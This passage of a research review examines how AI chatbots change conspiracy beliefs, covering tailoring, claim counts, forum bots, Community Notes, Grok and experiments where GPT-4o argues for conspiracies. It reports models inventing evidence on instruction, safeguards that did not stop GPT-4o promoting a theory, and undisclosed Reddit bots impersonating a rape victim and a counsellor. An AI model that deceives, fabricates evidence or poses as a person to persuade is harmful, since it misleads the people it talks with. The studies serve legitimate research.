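Telling people that the AI is meant to persuade them may also make it slightly less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of conversations on political issues, reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. The result in *Just the Facts* is compatible with this, because the plausible range for the announcement's effect ran from 6.1 points less belief change to 2.5 points more.

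### Tailoring to a person's reasons or values

In all eight versions of the conversation in *Just the Facts*, the model received the participant's own reasons. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tailoring, which is often the first explanation people give for why AI dialogues work.

The two experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy* compared different kinds of tailoring among Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In one version, the model argued from facts about the participant's own claim. In another, it also received a summary of the participant's values and tried to fit its arguments to them without making this obvious. In a third, participants had a conversation with a model instructed to reject the claim without using counterevidence or reasoning, much like the no-facts version above. The third version is described as a simple statement that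 the claim was wrong, which leaves out the conversation.

The table shows differences in belief on 0-to-100 scales, from the main analysis in the supplement to *Dialogues on Democracy*. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Participant's own claim | Fraud changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: facts against bare statement | −4.1 | −3.7 |
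| First experiment: facts and values against bare statement | −2.2* | −2.8 |
| Second experiment: facts against talk about pets | −4.4 | −5.1 |
| Second experiment: bare statement against talk about pets | +0.2* | −2.3* |

Adding an appeal to values had no detectable benefit. This result doesn't show whether such an appeal could work without facts, because in the values version the model also had instructions to argue from the participant's own reasoning.

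The results for participants' own claims support the idea that evidence matters, since the bare statement didn't reduce belief in those claims. The results are less clear for the broader belief that fraud changed the outcome of the election. In the second experiment's preregistered sample, the bare statement lowered that belief by 3.3 points and the factual dialogue lowered it by 2.8. Differences between models could also have affected the comparison, because GPT-4o delivered the bare statement and GPT-4 Turbo held the factual dialogues.

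All these effects are much smaller than the 10.6 points for election fraud theories in the 2024 trial. The participants came from Lucid's less attentive panel, and all were Republicans asked about their own party's claim shortly before an election. Either factor could explain part of the gap.

The largest test of personalisation used ordinary political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 issues. In some conversations, the model knew the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some it had also learned from personal details such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1 point.

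That result is weaker evidence about conspiracy theories than it seems, because a model given no information about a person in advance can still respond to what the person says during the conversation. Political arguments are also fairly predictable, whereas believers in the same conspiracy theory often cite quite different evidence for it, as Rabb and colleagues found for antisemitic theories.

Two results described earlier give mixed evidence on whether facts need to be tailored to the person. After the shootings of Trump and Kirk, Costello and colleagues found that a fixed list of facts lowered belief far less than a dialogue, which suggests that tailoring matters. But the dialogue also lasted longer and let people object. Stagnaro and colleagues raised Republicans' confidence in elections by about 10 points with lessons that were largely the same for everyone, so facts can evidently work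 without much tailoring if people study enough of them. Tailoring may mainly save time, by picking out the few facts that bear on a person's reasons.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions about how to persuade. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. That basic instruction still did better than deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's experiences, and moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own morals.

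The number of checkable claims in a conversation was one of the best predictors of how much it changed opinions. Each extra claim went with an average further change of 0.3 points. But the extra claims were less reliable. When instructed to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

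False claims seem to have been a by-product of the models' search for more material. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in later experiments that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

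The later experiments also directly tested whether it matters how much the AI says. The AI moved political opinions about 4 points further than elite debaters who had practised against it. The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters did. Its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage disappeared.

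But the limited AI still had about 70% of its original effect with a third of the claims, so the first dozen claims seem to produce most of the effect. This helps to explain why short replies did not measurably weaken the effect in *Just the Facts*, where they reduced the number of claims only from 26 to 18. At 0.3 points per claim, that reduction would lower the effect by about 2.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect. The calculation is rough because one set of experiments measured political opinions and the other measured belief in conspiracy theories.

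People therefore respond to specific claims that look like relevant evidence, not only to facts, and they are poor at noticing when those claims are false. An LLM can also use such claims to argue for a conspiracy theory, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

### What the ban on facts also removed

The no-facts instructions in *Just the Facts* banned evidence and also left out a phrase from the standard instructions, under which the model was to argue "based on their reasoning", meaning the participant's. Someone who asks about melting steel and gets a story about grieving families may conclude that the AI has no answer. The poor result could be due to the model's failure to respond to the person as well as its lack of evidence.

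The number of specific factual claims also fell, from about 13 per conversation in the other versions to 0.7, and the total number of claims fell to roughly 7. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the evidence's quality from the effect of its quantity. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of claims the same and varying only how closely they bear on the person's reasons.

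The effort of writing out a theory and the evidence for it is a less likely explanation for the drop in belief, because people in the second experiment's control group did the same writing and hardly changed their minds.

Talking with a capable chatbot was still new to many people in early 2024, so some of the effect might have come from surprise. However, the second experiment of *Just the Facts* used GPT-5.2, a much later model, and produced an effect of 13 points, about as large as those in 2024. This is evidence against the novelty explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a better model could have made up for a loss of novelty.

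The AI's arguments might also have been new to participants. People who said they had heard many counterarguments before changed their beliefs about as much as others, which suggests that having heard opposing views does not weaken the effect. But Costello and colleagues did not ask whether participants had heard the particular arguments the AI used. Most people who have argued about the Kennedy assassination have probably never read a detailed answer to the evidence they find most convincing.

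### A single message instead of a conversation

In the second experiment, 364 participants read one message that GPT-5.2 wrote in response to their theory and their reasons for believing it, and could not reply. Their belief fell by 10.3 points more than in the control group, compared with 13.1 points for the full conversation. The single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%), so most of the effect does not depend on several turns, though they may help.

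The political experiments are consistent with this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, so the messages had 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect.

In *Just the Facts*, a single written rebuttal had an effect of d = 0.69, about four times the average of 0.16 in Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, so the written format cannot be why older rebuttals looked weak. Part of the difference comes from testing only believers, on the exact belief the rebuttal addressed. The participants had also just written down their reasons for the belief and were being paid to read the reply.

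We don't know how much of the remaining difference is due to tailoring. Researchers could test this by giving half of the believers in a theory each a message written for them personally, and the other half each a message written for someone else who believes the same theory. If both worked equally well, an organisation could write one good rebuttal for each theory and would not need an AI to answer people individually.

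Until somebody runs that test, the tailored message is the best-supported low-effort alternative to a conversation. The sender needs to know only the theory and the person's reasons, which people could enter in a short web form. Readers are also less likely to drop out. In the experiment, 0.8% of those who received the message left before the final rating, compared with 5.1% of those in the conversation.

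Outside a paid study, that difference could decide which method does more good. The conversation has about 1.28 times the effect of the message, so the message would lower average belief more if over 28% more people read it to the end than finished the conversation. For example, if 40 out of 100 visitors would finish the conversation, about 51 would have to read the whole message for it to have the same effect.

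A person can also check a single message before sending it, which is impossible in a live conversation. This is a considerable advantage if readers cannot tell true claims from false ones. But Costello and colleagues measured belief only immediately after the message, so nobody knows whether its effect lasts as long as a conversation's. They also did not test a short standalone message, which is what most people would be willing to read.

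## Corrections posted in online communities by people and bots

A reply under a social media post is a short, standalone message, but people read it under very different conditions from those of a survey experiment. Survey participants are paid to read to the end, read alone and cannot block the researcher. Users of Reddit or X (formerly Twitter) are not paid and can stop reading at any point. The reply is public, so a believer who concedes a point does so in front of friends. Other members can answer with more arguments for the theory, and the moderators, who may be believers too, can delete the reply or ban its sender.

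Schirch and colleagues note that some people who write counterspeech hope to change the person who posted, while others want to support the people under attack or influence those scrolling past. A public reply that doesn't change the poster's mind can still help other readers.

Researchers can rarely ask people in these communities what they believe, so they usually count visible behaviour, such as likes, deletions and new posts. Schirch and colleagues warn that such counts can mislead, because a post that amuses or angers people may get many views without changing anyone's attitude. Even studies of the same campaign can disagree. Reconquista Internet, a group of German volunteers, answered an organised "troll army" that spread hate speech. One study found that the volunteers often copied their opponents' hostile tone, and another found that their efforts worked.

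### Early evidence from Facebook and Twitter

In *Debunking in a world of tribes*, Zollo, Bessi and colleagues (2017) examined the public activity of 54 million US Facebook users between 2010 and 2014. They collected posts from 83 science pages, 330 conspiracy pages and 66 pages that debunked conspiracy theories. They counted people as conspiracy users if at least 95% of their likes went to conspiracy pages rather than science pages.

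Only 117,736 of 9.8 million conspiracy users (1.2%) ever commented on any of the 50,220 debunking posts, according to *Dealing with digital misinformation*, a later article on the same data. Conspiracy users gave only 7% of the likes on those posts, while science users gave 67%, so the debunkers were mostly talking to people who already agreed with them. The posts probably reached more than 1.2% of conspiracy users, since some would have seen one without commenting.

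The few conspiracy users who commented on debunking posts became more active on conspiracy pages afterwards. Those who never commented were 1.76 times as likely to stop interacting with conspiracy content. Zollo and colleagues took this as a sign that debunking increases people's commitment to their own side.

The data can't show that debunking caused people to like more conspiracy posts or stay active longer. People who commented on debunking posts commented more on everything. Someone whose interest in a theory is growing may start arguing with debunkers and liking more conspiracy posts at the same time. A user who stays active for three years also has far more chances to come across a debunking post than one who loses interest after a month, so long activity and contact with debunkers would be correlated even if debunking had no effect.

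A Twitter experiment provides better evidence. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) had bots correct 2,000 users who had shared false political news. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* describes the design. The users had posted one of 11 stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked, such as a claim that Donald Trump once evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The bots looked like ordinary people and had at least 1,000 followers each. They replied politely that the story might not be true and linked to Snopes.

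In the next 24 hours, the news sources that these users retweeted were about 1% less accurate and over 1% more partisan, and the language of their retweets was about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a public correction makes people think about embarrassment instead of accuracy. This would affect retweets because people make them quickly, but they take more time over their own tweets. The effect was slightly larger when the correcting account seemed to share their politics, so dislike of the other party does not explain it.

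These changes are small and cover a single day. They don't show the kind of backfire effect that researchers look for in surveys, because nobody asked the users whether they still believed the story. A person could accept the correction, feel humiliated and retweet something worse an hour later. Public correction may therefore do harm that a survey of beliefs would not detect.

### Labelled bots in two conspiracy communities

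In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions*, Zhong, Phadke and colleagues (2025) tested AI-assisted replies inside communities of believers. They chose two Reddit forums that allowed bots, r/climateskeptics (about 43,000 subscribers) and r/conspiracy (about 2 million). They treat climate denial as a conspiracy theory because many members think that scientists and governments invent or distort the evidence for their own ends.

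The researchers first used a statistical method to find insider terms, the words that members of r/climateskeptics use much more than people in other forums. They then removed terms that were too general or had fallen out of use. The remaining terms included "albedo", "chaos theory", "climate alarmism" and "mid-Holocene", a period thousands of years ago that members mention because they think the climate was warmer then. Zhong and colleagues hoped that a reply in the community's vocabulary would seem less like an attack from outside.

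They wrote a counterargument for each term, and six researchers made the messages more polite. ChatGPT then produced variations, which people checked and edited. The team also used a language model that classifies emotions to make sure the messages sounded positive. A typical reply about the mid-Holocene thanked the member for sharing, pointed out that changes then were much slower than today's, linked to a source and asked for the member's opinion.

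New accounts have little standing on Reddit, so the team spent a few weeks building a reputation for its five bots by posting in forums about video games. In a three-day pilot, people tailored each reply. Two bots then searched for insider terms and answered automatically, taking turns every 30 minutes. When the bots became too noticeable in r/climateskeptics, the researchers moved them to r/conspiracy. The deployment ended in October 2023.

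#### Replies that missed the subject

The bots posted only 62 replies. The next table shows how many were relevant to the discussion.

| Forum | Replies | Relevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/climateskeptics | 46 | 36 | 78% |
| r/conspiracy | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Both | 62 | 42 | 68% |

The bots matched words regardless of their meaning, so when a member of r/conspiracy mentioned chaos theory in a discussion unrelated to the climate, a bot replied about the climate. The system did much worse in r/conspiracy because its list of terms came from the other forum. A current LLM could read the whole discussion before deciding whether to reply, so this fault should be easy to fix.

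Weak content is another problem. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to answer comments that promoted conspiracy theories, using strategies from psychological research. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial. These models are also old now, but the result is a useful warning because specific evidence seemed to account for most of the effect in the AI debunking dialogues. One of the climate bots' messages gave a believer nothing to reconsider, since it said only that the evidence on greenhouse gases was fascinating and asked for the member's view.

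#### How members responded

Zhong and colleagues found that climate deniers engaged more when a reply linked to a source. Of 19 people who got such a reply, 13 responded in a positive tone and discussed details of the source. One of them objected to "weasel words" in the linked article, such as "could" and "most likely". Another described measuring heat transfer in an earlier job and finding that the models did not fit. When a reply had no link, deniers often asked for evidence or offered their own.

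Deniers often answered emotionally when a reply mentioned "climate scientists" or "alarmist" views. One member calmly argued that population growth caused the warming. When a bot then mentioned the scientific consensus, the member replied that there was no consensus, "only bought-off scientists". Theories about self-sealing beliefs predict this response, in which a believer treats an appeal to experts as evidence of the plot. Of the 15 people whose original posts were neutral or curious, most stayed that way and 4 became more positive.

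The replies also drew in members who accepted climate science. When a denier dismissed the consensus, one of these members argued that even the lower estimate, 88% of climate scientists, was a strong consensus. The bots had made it easier for a member to speak up, whom others in the forum may trust more than a bot.

Zhong and colleagues report that no denier changed their opinion. A response counted as "positive" if its tone was friendly or interested, even if it rejected everything the bot had said. One member replied, "I'm sorry my friend", then denied that sea levels had changed. Engaging with the bot may bring deniers closer to changing their minds, but it may also give them practice in defending the theory.

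The study had no control group, so it can't show what members would have written without the bots. The researchers also do not report randomly choosing which replies would contain a link, and topics with good sources may attract calmer discussions. The researchers had planned to compare versions of the message statistically but could not post enough messages.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It reports the number of replies that gave deniers linked evidence as 22 of 49 in one place and 19 of 49 in another, and the number of relevant replies to deniers as 30 and later as 40. Only 30 fits the rest of the data, since 42 replies were relevant in total and 12 of those went to supporters of climate science. The 49 can't be a count of relevant replies, because it exceeds that total. These conflicts make the exact shares unreliable but don't affect the main observation that nobody changed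 their mind.

#### The moderators' answer

The moderators of r/climateskeptics banned several of the bots without giving a reason and did not answer the researchers' questions. The forum's rules allowed bots, and other bots were active there. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the community was rejecting an outside attempt to discuss climate science, though moderators of any forum might have banned bots that posted irrelevant replies.

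A message that annoys believers gets a low rating in a survey experiment, but in a forum it can end the whole correction effort, and a poor reply undermines every later reply from the same account. An organisation that wanted to correct claims in such a forum for years would have to keep the goodwill of the forum's moderators, which seems hard when its purpose is to argue against what the forum stands for.

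### LLM replies to people who post hate

Randomised experiments with AI replies on social media have mostly dealt with hate speech. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,664 Twitter users who had posted hateful messages in June and July 2024. Users in four groups each received one public reply, and a control group received none. The reply either asked for empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to the user's reputation. It was either ready-made or written for that particular post by Llama 3, an LLM from Meta.

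The researchers followed the users for two weeks. The table shows the unadjusted results.

| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Ready-made, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Ready-made, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| LLM, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| LLM, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

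Only the ready-made warning did clearly better than no reply, with users writing about one fewer hateful post after receiving it (p = 0.022). The LLM's warning did worse than the ready-made one by 0.84 posts, after adjusting for differences between users. Users wrote more toxic language after the LLM's appeal to empathy than after the ready-made appeal. Those who received the LLM's appeal were also less likely to delete their hateful post than users who received no reply.

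The evidence for the title's claim that generative AI "may backfire" is weak. The main analysis compares four kinds of reply with the control group and LLM replies with ready-made ones, on three outcomes each, for a total of 18 tests. If no reply had any effect, about one of the 18 would still give a p-value below 0.05. Four did, with p-values between 0.022 and 0.048, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for so many tests. The drop in deletions was almost as large after the ready-made appeal to empathy, where it just missed significance. If the drop is real, the appeal to empathy probably caused it, not the LLM. Perhaps some users felt that deleting a post after a public rebuke would look like giving in.

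The safer conclusion is that the LLM's replies did not help. This is disappointing because the experiment copied much of its design from Hangartner's, in which appeals to empathy had slightly reduced racist posts. Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter had since become more hostile and that users had less reason to fear consequences.

The experiment doesn't contradict the results of the AI debunking dialogues. The LLM wrote one message, with instructions to evoke empathy or issue a warning rather than give evidence against a claim. Costello's model also lost most of its effect when it could not use facts. No comparable field experiment has yet shown what happens when an LLM publicly answers a conspiracy theorist with specific evidence.

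*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) is more favourable to tailored replies. It compared replies adapted to the user's profile, the conversation and the community's norms. However, it measured how good the replies seemed to people, and a reply that an outsider finds persuasive may still irritate the person it addresses. Similarly, in the vaccine interviews, people could like a reply without changing their minds.

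### Effects on people who are watching

Onlookers can change their minds more easily than the person who posted because nobody knows what they thought before. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI replies affect how onlookers react to a post. They found Polish tweets expressing hatred of Ukrainian refugees and randomly assigned them to receive a reply or not. GPT-4 wrote the replies using 23 articles that the team had verified. The final groups contained 753 tweets with a reply and 729 without.

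The researchers measured the number of new likes per new view:

engagement = increase in likes / increase in views

Podolak and colleagues looked separately at original tweets and at tweets that were replies. Among original tweets with at least 10 new views, engagement was 2.7% with an AI reply and 3.5% without, a reduction of 23%. Among those with at least 100 new views, the reduction was 8% and not statistically significant. Engagement with tweets that were replies did not change significantly either. Podolak and colleagues explain that people notice a reply directly below an original tweet but may never see one deep in a discussion.

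The result is encouraging but fragile, since only one of the four comparisons was significant. A missing like is also weak evidence of a changed mind, because people may have agreed with the tweet but preferred not to endorse it once somebody had objected. Discouraging endorsements in this way may be useful against hate speech, but it would leave belief in a conspiracy theory unchanged.

The system needed a lot of supervision. People read 1,282 draft replies and rejected 406 of them. A fully automatic bot would have sent 238 of those to tweets that were not hateful. The other rejected drafts had problems such as poor quality, irrelevance or invented facts. Rejecting drafts may also have made the groups less comparable, because the tweets that got no replies were not screened in this way.

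Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied onlookers more directly with a chatbot called Civilbot. They recruited members of online communities who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each participant chose eight topics and read a hateful post and Civilbot's reply on each. Participants answered questions before and after, and also gave interviews. The replies varied in whether they asked a question, whether their tone was positive or negative, and whether they appealed to reason or to feelings.

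Participants generally found Civilbot credible and took its replies as a sign of what the community considers acceptable. They found its arguments shallow and less convincing. Appeals to reason were relatively effective, particularly in a positive tone, which is consistent with the experiments on AI conversations about conspiracy theories.

A good bot reply encouraged some participants to reply too, but others felt that the bot had already done the job. A bad one discouraged some participants and prompted others to write a better reply. If bots answer every false claim, human members may stop doing so, even though believers may find a fellow member harder to dismiss than a machine. This concern is speculative, because Wang and colleagues asked about intentions in an artificial setting. Their participants also opposed hate speech from the start, so the study can't show whether a reply would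 persuade an undecided reader.

### Community Notes and fact-checks by Grok

In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if an algorithm finds that people with different viewpoints consider it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but it probably also means that posts about the most divisive theories, such as those about stolen elections, often get no note because the two sides can't agree on one.

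*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes that both people and LLMs write notes but only people rate them. The ratings are also used to train the LLMs to write better notes. X now uses such a system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the notes that X shows broadly. Most of the AI notes that raters approved were on posts for which no person had proposed a note. People's notes still often do well on fast-moving topics and on topics that need nuanced judgment.

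AI notes are good but not better than the best human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, found that 18.0% of human-written notes earned the "helpful" status needed for display, compared with 13.1% of notes by the researchers' LLM writer. A minority of skilled volunteers raises the human average, so the LLM still did better than 85% of individual human writers. The LLM was also at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

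Successful human notes took a median of 5.9 hours to reach helpful status, and the LLM's took 7.4 hours. An LLM can write a note in seconds, so most of the delay comes from leaving the decision to human raters. Many people will have read a popular post before its note appears.

A helpful rating shows that raters from different camps approve of the note. This is a sensible test of fairness, but it doesn't measure readers' beliefs. A follower of the theory may scroll past the note or see it as censorship.

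Users of X can also tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, in a reply to ask whether a post is true. It answers publicly, usually within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) reviews several studies of this habit. One counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or about 6,400 a day. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

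On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Grok's rate reflects the difficulty of the posts as much as its own performance. When professionals disagree on about four posts in ten, a bot that gives a confident verdict will often seem biased to someone.

These bots have two advantages over those on Reddit. Somebody has asked for the answer, so nobody can complain that a stranger intruded, and the platform runs or permits the bot, so a forum's moderators are less likely to ban it. But the person who asks usually doubts the post and is not the believer who wrote it, and some people tag the bot only to mock the poster. Another study of 169,137 exchanges found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences. The posts people ask about also overlap little with those that receive Community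 Notes, so together the two systems cover more posts than either does alone.

### Undisclosed bots on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used bots to test AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the bots wrote 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

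Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one bot posed as a rape victim, another as a counsellor for people who had suffered abuse, and another as a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers also tailored some arguments to individual users. According to The Decoder, they said they used only broad characteristics, but their preregistered plan was to have the model use personal information. In their instructions, they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

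The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that announcing the bots would have made the study impossible, and that a person had checked every comment for harm. They also pointed out that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views.

Critics raised several objections:

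- The users never agreed to take part. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in research is a service, so researchers have to inform people of the risks even when these are low.
- The bots did more than hide that they were AI. They also claimed identities and experiences that they did not have, such as surviving a sexual assault.
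- The experiment may have damaged the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to other people there.
- The moderators said they had helped many research teams and would have been open to an approach. They mentioned that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving any users.

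The university's ethics committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and that the university then said the results would not be published. The committee told SWI swissinfo.ch that it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments begin.

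The 137 deltas are poor evidence as well as controversial. The results weren't published, so outsiders can't check how the bots compared with people. A delta may mean only that the poster found one argument interesting. Most importantly, people on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, unlike members of a conspiracy forum.

Researchers often run these experiments in secret. The bots that corrected false news in 2021 passed as people, and so did the accounts in Bär's experiment, which posted about sunsets to seem natural. Bär and colleagues argued that Twitter users accept replies from strangers when they agree to the platform's terms. They also told the users about the experiment afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which 15 did. Users who agree to receive replies have not agreed to take part in an experiment, but one polite or stern reply is a much smaller intrusion than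 a false story about rape.

Zhong and colleagues called their approach a middle ground. Their bots' profiles labeled them as research bots, but the replies did not, so many members may never have noticed. They also report varying the wording so that members would not feel they were talking to an automated account, which partly defeated the purpose of the label.

Survey experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure weakens the effect. Even if it does, there are practical as well as ethical reasons for disclosure when the subject is a conspiracy theory. If a health agency secretly ran bots to change people's views on vaccines, several actors really would be coordinating in secret on a matter of public interest, and exposure would give believers a true conspiracy to cite. Moderators and platforms are good at exposing bots. 404 Media reports that Reddit's spam filters had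 hidden 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts from other users before the experiment became public.

One way to avoid the problem is to have people write the replies with support from AI. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a report from the Bavarian research institute bidt, recommends this approach. AI can help people find harmful posts, decide whether to answer, draft a reply and deal with the reactions. They remain responsible for what appears under their names, but the number of replies again depends on how many people volunteer.

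### How many believers a chatbot would reach

The average effect on everyone who holds a belief depends on how many of them a message reaches. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that 1% of the people who believe a theory open a debunking chat, that 60% of those finish it, and that belief falls by 7 points among those who finish:

0.01 × 0.60 × 7 points = 0.042 points

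Averaged over all believers, belief falls by about 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is too small a change for any survey to detect. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Believers who open the chat | Share of those who finish | Fall among those who finish | Average fall among all believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 7 points | 0.04 points |
| 1% | 20% | 7 points | 0.01 points |
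| 1% | 60% | 14 points | 0.08 points |
| 10% | 60% | 7 points | 0.42 points |

Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the average drop in belief across all believers to just 0.08 points. Reaching ten times as many believers would multiply the original average by ten, and reach has far more room for improvement than persuasion. A short message that lowers belief by one point would match the original example if 4.2% of believers read it.

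A tiny average effect can still mean that many people change their minds. If 10 million people hold the belief, 60,000 would finish the chat. In the trial on COVID-19 theories, about one in nine participants became a sceptic because of the conversation. At that rate, almost 6,700 people would become sceptics, at little cost per person. This calculation assumes that the effect doesn't fade and that volunteers respond like paid participants.

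The few real data on uptake do not suggest that these assumptions are too pessimistic. Most of DebunkBot.com's 30,000 visitors left before the end, so 60% is generous for a public website. On Facebook, 1.2% of conspiracy users commented on a debunking post in five years, although 66 pages were publishing such posts on a site these people already used. A separate website would first have to draw them away from Facebook.

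The 1.5 million requests to Grok and Perplexity show that people will ask an AI to check a claim when they can do so without leaving the page. The obvious next experiment would offer a longer conversation at that point to both the person who wrote the post and the one who doubted it, with a control group that receives no offer. It would need to count everyone who saw the offer, including those who ignored it, because measuring the effect only among people who accept would hide how many people the conversation failed to reach.

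## AI systems that argue for conspiracies

An AI system that can lower conspiracy beliefs at scale might also be able to raise them. There is some reason to hope it would be worse at raising them, because real evidence for a false theory is much scarcer than evidence against it, and people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one. But a model can also invent evidence, and Hackenburg's political experiments suggest that people rarely notice when a chatbot's claims are false.

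Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 US adults to compare debunking conspiracy theories with arguing for them, which they call "bunking".

### The same conversation in both directions

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. If they had tested bunking on sceptics and debunking on believers, any difference might have come from the people rather than the arguments.

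Half of the participants, chosen at random, then talked with a model instructed to argue that the theory was true, and the other half talked with one instructed to argue that it was false. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in both cases, except in the third experiment. Participants could send up to ten messages or stop after two, and conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

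The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to almost never refuse a request. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, and both spread to theories that the conversation had not covered.

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's normal safeguards. The safeguards made no apparent difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the bunking conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. After GPT-4o endorsed the idea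 and made up evidence for it, the rating rose to 99.

Debunking produced very large changes in belief more often than bunking did. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the direction the model argued for, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Costello and colleagues suggest that bunking persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up. The scale may explain part of the difference, because the average participant started at 55 and so had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could fall by 40 points but rise by only 35.

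Participants liked the model better when it argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5), reported learning more new information from it (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10) and found it less adversarial. They did not think it was more biased. Their trust in AI increased after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more when the model argued for the theory. A developer who chose between these models by user ratings would therefore have picked the one that misled people. However, a pooled analysis in the paper shows better ratings for debunking, which conflicts with the abstract and with the separate results of the first two experiments.

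People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade both toward and away from conspiracy beliefs, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views and age were not reliably associated with how much people's beliefs changed.

#### Correcting the false beliefs

Before participants in the bunking group left, the researchers told them that the AI had probably given them false information. A new instance of GPT-4o, given the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief had reached 99 finished at 10.

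A belief that an AI has just created is therefore easy to reverse, at least within minutes and under these conditions. People misled by a propagandist's chatbot would not immediately be told they had been deceived and given a point-by-point correction. Telling participants about the deception also made the researchers' preferred answer obvious, so a demand effect could explain some of the drop in belief. Nobody knows how long the false belief would have lasted without a correction, and this would be hard to test ethically because researchers would have to send people home misled.

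### An instruction to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the standard GPT-4o a truth constraint: they still told it to persuade, but no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the three experiments with GPT-4o. A claim counts as false if it supported the model's side and an automated fact-checker scored its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

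| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against | Rise in belief (points) | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
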